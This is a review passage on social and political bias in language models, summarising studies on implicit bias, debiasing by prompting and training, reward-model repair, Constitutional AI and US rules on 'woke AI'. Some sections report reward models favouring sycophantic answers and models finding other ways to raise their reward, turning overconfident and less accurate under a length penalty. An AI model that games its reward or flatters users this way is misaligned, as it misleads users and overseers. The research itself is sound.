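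Lee and Lai (2025), in *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models*, counted reasoning tokens instead of seconds. They told five models to put every man's name in one category and every woman's name in another, then gave them a name such as "Steve" to sort. The rule followed the usual association in half the trials and reversed it in the other half. They ran ten such tests, including two with no social content (flowers versus insects, and musical instruments versus weapons).

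In most of the tests, o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3 8B used more tokens when the rule reversed the association. On average, o3-mini used 53% more. However, the flower and instrument tests showed the same pattern, so the extra tokens may reflect a general response to unusual instructions. The rule also determined the right answer, so longer reasoning does not by itself show that a model would discriminate.

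Claude 3.7 Sonnet did the opposite on the tests about race and gender, using more tokens when the rule followed the stereotype. It discussed the task's connection with bias in 88% of its reasoning, compared with under 4% for the other models whose reasoning the researchers could read. Of o3-mini's refusals, 85% were of rules that contradicted a stereotype, while 84% of Claude's were of rules that followed one. Lee and Lai think different safety training probably explains these differences, but they could not check because they did not have versions of the models without it.

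Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, measured the models' answers instead of their effort. In one test, they gave each model a list of words, half about careers and half about family, and had it assign each word to "Ben" or "Julia". The score is the share of career words assigned to Ben, plus the share of family words assigned to Julia, minus 1. If Ben gets six of seven career words and Julia gets five of seven family words, the score is 6/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.57. Random assignment gives 0 on average, and complete stereotyping gives 1. The table shows the average scores across 15 stereotypes.

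| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 / o3 | 0.413 | 0.130 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.589 | 0.181 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.519 | 0.491 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.462 | 0.461 |

Reasoning greatly reduced the score for Claude but had no significant effect on Gemini or Llama. The Claude result is more informative than the GPT one because the researchers switched reasoning on and off in the same model. GPT-4.1 and o3 are different models, so reasoning may not account for the whole difference between them. For Llama, the researchers could only ask the model to think step by step.

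Apsel and Jones then tested words with no connection to social groups. "Cause", for example, is neutral but often appears near words for bad things, such as "damage" and "illness". Reasoning did not reduce the models' associations with such words, which suggests that it does not weaken learned associations in general. It may instead help a model detect that a task involves a stereotype and apply what it learned in post-training. Consistent with this, reasoning helped most with associations between race and guilt, which are easy to recognise as prejudice, and least with words for skin tone such as "dark" and "light", which have many other uses.

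In *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models*, Jia, Wen and colleagues (2026) found implicit bias in all ten models they tested, and step-by-step reasoning did not significantly reduce it. The models with stronger implicit associations on word tests also made more discriminatory choices in simulated medical decisions.

These findings are compatible with those of Lee and Lai. A model can use more tokens on an unfamiliar pairing and still give a fair answer, and the extra reasoning may be why the answer is fair. Counting tokens can't distinguish a model that struggles against a stereotype from one that corrects for it.

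### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the tests measure. Suppose a base model answers an open BBQ question with the stereotype 60% of the time, with its opposite 30% of the time and with "unknown" 10% of the time. Feedback then makes "unknown" about 290 times as likely relative to the other two answers, but the stereotype is still twice as likely as its opposite.

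| | Stereotype | Opposite | Unknown | BBQ bias score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before feedback | 60% | 30% | 10% | 30% |
| After feedback | 2% | 1% | 97% | 1% |

On BBQ, the bias has almost disappeared. But the stereotype is still twice as likely as its opposite, so a test that compares only those two would also be correct in finding no improvement. The change helps a user who asks an open question, but it may not help an employer who makes the model choose between two applicants.

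General preference data probably contains few comparisons between a stereotype and its opposite. The HH data that Li, Barnhart and their colleagues used is several years old, and companies now train on much larger collections that they rarely publish. That general feedback failed to remove covert bias therefore does not show that feedback designed to reduce bias would fail too.

Model size could also matter, but its effect is hard to isolate. Li and colleagues used models with up to 7 billion parameters, Barnhart and colleagues trained models of about the same size, and Yahia and colleagues exchanged activity only in models with about 1 billion. Sun and colleagues found very high rates of stereotyped pairing in post-trained Llama models with both 8 and 70 billion parameters, so at least that result is not limited to small models. Outside researchers cannot compare the largest commercial models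 before and after post-training, because the developers release only the post-trained versions.

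## Training and prompting methods aimed directly at bias

When general feedback leaves bias in place, developers can target it directly by changing the prompt, the training examples, the reward model or the instructions that guide the feedback. These methods often work on the test researchers designed them for, but the gains don't always carry over to other tests. Developers also have to decide what counts as an unbiased answer.

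### Eight methods on the same questions

Researchers had tested earlier methods on different models and with different measures, which made the results hard to compare. Xu, He and colleagues (2025), in *BiasFreeBench*, compared eight methods under the same conditions. Four of them change only the prompt:

- Self-Awareness adds a warning about bias to the end of the question.
- Self-Reflection asks the model to check its first answer for bias and answer again.
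- Self-Help has the model rewrite the question to remove anything that might lead to a biased answer, then asks the new version in a fresh conversation.
- Chain-of-Thought tells the model to reason step by step about how to avoid bias.

The other four change the model itself:

- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains it on answers from StereoSet that contradict a stereotype. For example, after a sentence about a physicist going to work, the target answer describes a young woman.
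- DPO uses such answers as the preferred ones and stereotyped answers as the rejected ones.
- Task Vector trains a copy of the model to give biased answers, measures how this changed each of its internal numbers, and changes the original model by the same amounts in the opposite direction.
- Safe RLHF trains one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm, then uses both scores in reinforcement learning.

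The first test uses BBQ questions whose text doesn't contain enough information to answer them. The prompt names two people and tells the model to choose one. The score is the percentage of answers that avoid the stereotype, either by naming the person it doesn't point to or by declining to choose. The second test, FairMT-Bench, uses five-turn conversations, and three automatic judges vote on whether the last answer is biased.

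The table shows average scores for the four models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on which the researchers tried all eight methods. The last column shows how training affected accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions unrelated to bias.

| Method | BBQ | FairMT-Bench | Change on BoolQ (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.0 | 68.9 | – |
| Self-Awareness | 66.1 | 91.4 | – |
| Self-Reflection | 75.5 | 86.5 | – |
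| Self-Help | 88.4 | 76.3 | – |
| Chain-of-Thought | 81.2 | 95.1 | – |
| SFT | 56.0 | 73.8 | −0.1 |
| DPO | 62.2 | 73.9 | −0.1 |
| Task Vector | 82.8 | 74.5 | −14.9 |
| Safe RLHF | 44.2 | 59.5 | +0.5 |

Prompting generally worked better than training. Chain-of-Thought was the best method for five of the study's seven models on BBQ and for all seven on FairMT-Bench. Self-Help did well on short questions, but when it rewrote long conversations, it sometimes changed their meaning. Task Vector was the only training method that rivalled the prompts on BBQ, but it damaged the models' other abilities. Besides the loss on BoolQ, it lowered accuracy on a test of cause and effect by 24 points on average. Safe RLHF usually made bias worse, apparently because rewarding helpfulness made the models less willing to answer "unknown".

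Xu and colleagues suggest that prompts work because models give more weight to the prompt than to what they learned in training. The training examples may also have been a poor match for the test. They taught the models to write the opposite of a stereotype, but when a BBQ question doesn't give enough information, the best answer is that it can't be determined.

The scoring favours caution, since a model that refused every BBQ question would score 100%, while one that picked one of the two people at random would score 50%. Xu and colleagues left out the questions whose text supplies the answer, so their results don't show whether a model warned about bias would still answer those correctly.

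Prompting also worked better in the larger of five versions of Qwen2.5, while the effect of training stayed about the same across sizes. This suggests prompts might work better still in today's much larger models. But a prompt only affects conversations that include it, and a business that builds its own product on a model may leave it out.

Training against one kind of bias sometimes reduced others. DPO with only gender examples did about as well across BBQ's nine categories as DPO with examples of every type, whereas SFT worked best with the full mixture. Most of this training helped Llama 3.1, but nearly all of it made Qwen2.5 worse.

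### Teaching a rule with two conditions

Some kinds of fairness require an answer to meet two conditions at once. For example, if recommendation letters tend to call men confident and women caring, a balanced letter might use both words for everyone. *Compositional Bias Control in Large Language Models* (Mahesh, 2025) tested whether a model could learn such a rule. The model had to complete sentences such as "The nurse was" using at least one of ten words about agency and at least one of ten about communion. The prompt didn't mention the rule, so the model could learn it only from training.

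Mahesh trained Llama 3.1 8B using either supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on 750 balanced sentences or direct preference optimization (DPO) on 750 pairs of a balanced and an unbalanced sentence. After SFT, 99.9% of the model's sentences were balanced. After DPO, only about 4.5% were, and 66% contained no word from either word list.

A preference pair shows that one sentence is better than another, but not that every sentence must meet both conditions. DPO's loss depends only on how the ratio between the two probabilities changes. Suppose a model initially gives a balanced sentence a probability of 0.1% and a one-sided sentence 10%. If training cuts the one-sided sentence to 0.01% and leaves the balanced one at 0.1%, the ratio improves a thousandfold and the loss falls. But the model still writes the balanced sentence only once in a thousand times. The probability taken from the one-sided sentence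 has moved to other sentences, including ones with no relevant words. SFT avoids this problem because it directly raises the probability of the balanced sentences.

Mahesh's experiment doesn't establish the paper's conclusion that preference learning cannot teach rules of this kind. Preference training multiplies the probabilities a model already has, and untrained models almost never wrote a balanced sentence. If a model writes one 0.1% of the time, multiplying the odds by 50 raises this to only about 5%. Developers usually fine-tune a model on good examples before they train it on preferences, and Mahesh did not test that combination. The DPO runs also used a quarter of the SFT runs' learning rate, so they may have changed the model less.

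The task on which SFT succeeded was also narrow. The training sentences came from 18 templates filled with the same 20 words that the test counted. The model applied the pattern to five occupations that were not in its training data, but it may not have learned to write a fair letter.

Mahesh also forced the model to include both kinds of word as it wrote. Every sentence then did so, but the model kept repeating only 13 of the 100 possible word pairs, such as "confident and caring". Deleting the part of the model's internal activity that distinguishes male from female words removed nearly all the descriptive words, so 95% of the sentences contained neither kind.

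### Training a model to rate two dialects alike

Counterfactual fine-tuning trains a model to treat two texts the same if they differ only in a feature that should not matter. Kondapally and colleagues used it to reduce bias against African American Language (AAL) in Llama 3.1 8B. They took the model's own ratings of Standard American English tweets on their 12 traits and trained it to give the same ratings to both the Standard English and AAL versions. They chose the Standard English ratings because these were less negative, and stress that they don't regard Standard English as a norm.

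When the model rated tweets one at a time, the gap between dialects shrank for half of the traits. The paper gives conflicting lists of which traits improved, so the count is more reliable than any claim about a particular trait. When the model rated both versions of a tweet side by side, the gap shrank for four traits and grew for eight, though most of these changes were smaller.

The model had learned to repeat a rating for a single tweet, and a side-by-side comparison is a different task that draws attention to the contrast.

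The mixed result may be partly due to the measure, Cohen's *d*, which divides the average gap by the standard deviation of the gaps. If fine-tuning reduces the average gap from 0.3 to 0.1 and the standard deviation from 0.5 to 0.1, *d* rises from 0.6 to 1.0, even though the model now treats the two dialects more alike.

Kondapally and colleagues also tried asking the model to be fair. This reduced the bias in side-by-side comparisons and sometimes worked better than fine-tuning, but the results varied with the prompt's wording and between runs.

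### Repairing the reward model

If a reward model gives higher scores to biased answers, training a language model with it will spread the bias. A developer can try to correct the reward model first. Fein and colleagues did this by finding a direction in the reward model's internal activity that corresponds to an unwanted preference. For example, they took pairs of answers that were identical except that one began with an expression of doubt. They averaged the reward model's activity for each kind of answer, and the difference between the averages gave the direction for doubt. They then removed it from the activity for every answer:

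new activity = h − (p · h) p

where h is the original activity and p is the direction, scaled to length 1. If h is (3, 4) and p is (1, 0), the new activity is (0, 4). The reward model can no longer use the first number, but keeps the second.

The repair reduced unwanted preferences based on length, expressions of doubt and an answer's position in a list. Average accuracy on a general test of reward models fell by at most 0.8 percentage points, from 70.1% to 69.3%.

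Sycophancy was harder to remove. Fein and colleagues selected questions that a reward model could answer correctly, then had the user suggest a wrong answer. The five reward models preferred the wrong answer 24% to 63% of the time. Removing a single direction could not reduce this without side effects, such as making the models less likely to agree with users who were right. The researchers expect other concepts, including fairness, to be similarly entangled with useful information.

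Correcting a bias can also create the opposite bias. Several newer reward models were trained on data that their developers had selected to prevent a preference for long answers. Fein and colleagues found that these models penalised long answers instead, and sometimes scored a short wrong answer higher than a long correct one.

### When one bias replaces another

Even if a fix removes the bias it targets, the language model may learn another way to raise its reward. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) showed this with answer length in *Reward Bias Substitution*. They trained Llama 3.2 3B with reinforcement learning and subtracted a penalty from the reward for every token in an answer. The strictest penalty was 8 points per 100 tokens. They repeated the training four times for each penalty size.

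| Result after training | No penalty | Strictest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Average confidence the model expressed | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on open factual questions | 56% | 41% |

The answers became shorter, as intended, but also more confident and less accurate. One explanation is that expressing doubt takes extra words, so a penalty on length discourages it. Many reward models already give confident answers higher scores, which adds to the effect. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, so a developer who checked only those scores and the length of the answers would think the fix had worked.

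Lamparth and colleagues prove that this problem affects any test that scores a repaired reward model on a fixed collection of answers, as developers usually do. Training changes which answers the language model writes, so the collection may contain few like the new ones. They construct four cases that no score based on the collection can distinguish, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer in it. In these cases, the repair succeeds, succeeds but increases another bias, only replaces one bias with another, or overcorrects.

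The researchers recommend training a language model with the repaired reward, or using that reward to select from many of the model's answers, and then measuring several traits in the results. They reviewed 30 published methods for reducing bias in preference training and found that none had enough reported evidence to rule out substitution.

They did not study social bias, but the same check could be useful for it. A penalty on stereotyped answers might lead a model to refuse more questions about certain groups or write blander letters for them. A developer would notice these changes only by examining the trained model's answers.

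### Feedback based on written principles

Developers can also write principles for how a model should behave and have an AI system apply them when it judges answers. Anthropic calls its version Constitutional AI and the list of principles the constitution. Each principle is an instruction such as "choose the response that is most respectful". Written principles make the developer's intentions easier to inspect than thousands of unexplained choices by raters do, but someone still has to write them.

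In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,002 adults in the United States to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's suggestions. After the team removed duplicates and unsuitable entries, 275 statements remained.

To protect minorities, the researchers did not simply choose the statements with the most votes. Software sorted participants into two groups according to how they had voted, and each statement received a consensus score:

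consensus = share of group A that agrees × share of group B that agrees

Suppose group A makes up three-quarters of the participants and group B the rest. If all of group A and 60% of group B support a statement, 90% of participants agree with it, but its consensus score is only 0.60. The researchers kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, as many as in Anthropic's own constitution. This put the cut-off at about 0.72, so this statement would have been left out.

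About half the ideas in the public constitution matched ones in Anthropic's. The public placed more emphasis on objectivity and accessibility for people with disabilities. Huang and colleagues then trained one model with each constitution, keeping the data, settings and random seed the same.

The model with the public constitution had lower bias scores in all nine BBQ categories, and the reduction was comparatively large for disability. The two models performed almost equally on tests of knowledge and mathematics, and raters found little difference in how helpful or harmless they were. This is promising evidence that the choice of principles affects bias. However, there was only one model for each constitution, so some of the difference could be due to chance. A general tendency to answer "unknown" more often would also lower every score, so the nine categories are not independent confirmations.

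The method is also limited by who took part. All participants lived in the United States and already knew something about generative AI, and the researchers could not balance the sample by race. Requiring agreement between groups favours uncontroversial rules, which may offer little guidance on questions that divide people.

### Giving each principle its own weight

A general principle such as "be fair" leaves the AI judge to decide how much weight to give fairness relative to everything else. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, made the weights explicit. They used a language model to turn Anthropic's constitution into 329 specific criteria and used 89 of them in their experiments. An AI judge scores an answer on each criterion, and the reward is a weighted sum of the scores. The researchers estimated the weights from another set of AI judgements, then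 adjusted some by hand.

This exposed a mistake that an ordinary reward model would have hidden. The constitution discourages sycophancy, but the weights estimated from Gemma's judgements rewarded it. Changing the sycophancy weight to a penalty made the trained model's ratings of a text depend less on whether the user said they liked it.

The criteria can also limit how much bias passes from preference data to the model. Gaebler and colleagues asked models to recommend one of two jobs to a person, one held mostly by men and one mostly by women. They corrupted the preference data by changing some choices to favour the stereotyped job. Models trained with ordinary reward models became more stereotyped as the corruption increased, even when they recommended films, while those trained with the weighted criteria hardly changed.

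To score discrimination, the judge checks whether the recommendation changes when the person's gender changes, but the score doesn't record which gender benefits. Rewards based on this score can therefore encourage or discourage unequal treatment in general, but they can't specifically encourage the model to favour women for nursing and men for engineering. The model could still learn some of this bias through other criteria that happen to be associated with stereotyped recommendations.

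Gaebler and colleagues trained the models to imitate the best of several existing answers. The protection might be weaker under reinforcement learning, which would give a model more opportunity to exploit gaps in the criteria.

The researchers could also make a model more liberal or more conservative by changing the weights on political arguments. Two of their three models reached or exceeded both ends of the political range found among existing models. They note that their method gives developers control over a model's priorities but doesn't show which priorities to choose.

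### Political neutrality as a target

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (November 2025) describes a test for political bias that uses 1,350 pairs of prompts. Each pair makes similar requests from opposing sides, such as an argument for Democratic health policy and one for Republican health policy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers on whether both requests received equally good help, whether the answers acknowledged opposing views, and whether the model refused.

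Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% on the first measure, even-handedness, followed by Grok 4 at 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 at 95%, GPT-5 at 89% and Llama 4 at 66%. Newer models have since replaced most of these, but the results show how much the choice of measure matters. Grok and Opus were almost equal in even-handedness, yet Opus acknowledged opposing views in 46% of its answers and Grok in only 34%. The two measures can differ because a model that writes two equally one-sided essays still counts as even-handed.

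The choice of grader also affects the results. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on 92% of pairs, but Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that their results differed most for Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair as even-handed when one answer was neutral in tone but did not do what the user had asked. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) reports that OpenAI had announced a month earlier that GPT-5 was less politically biased than OpenAI's previous models, based on its own test. Each company judged its models by a standard it had chosen, and Anthropic acknowledges that there is no agreed definition of political bias or way to measure it.

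Anthropic also trains Claude to avoid giving personal opinions on subjects such as abortion and gun control. This could count as a fault if a model is judged by how well its answers represent people's views. Huang and colleagues tested how closely their models' answers matched those of Americans with different political views. The model with the public constitution matched every group slightly less well than the other model did, probably because it declined to give an opinion more often, which also made it more neutral in one sense.

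The US government has chosen a target for the models it buys. President Trump signed an executive order in July 2025 against "woke AI" in federal agencies. According to Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025), the order counts "diversity, equity, and inclusion" among the ideological biases that purchased models must not contain. In December, the director of the Office of Management and Budget told agencies how to apply it. Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, sets out two requirements:

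- Truth-seeking means that a model answers factual questions truthfully and acknowledges uncertainty when the evidence is incomplete or contradictory.
- Ideological neutrality means that developers do not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers, unless the user asks for such judgements or can readily see them.

These requirements can conflict with each other when the evidence favours one party's position, and they can conflict with other ideas of fairness. For example, a developer who secretly adjusts a model to portray more women as executives may be correcting a stereotype by one standard but promoting a social agenda by the other.

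The memorandum sets no test or passing score. Agencies must ask vendors for documents such as a summary of the model's training and evaluation, and provide a way for users to report violations. They may also ask for the results of bias tests, including tests with paired political prompts. If a vendor refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies, and the Department of Energy (2026) issued a letter in May to implement the memorandum.

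Agencies can also ask vendors to disclose any changes they made to comply with another government's rules. A company that reduces demographic bias to satisfy the European Union's AI Act might therefore have to explain that work to an American agency that defines bias differently.
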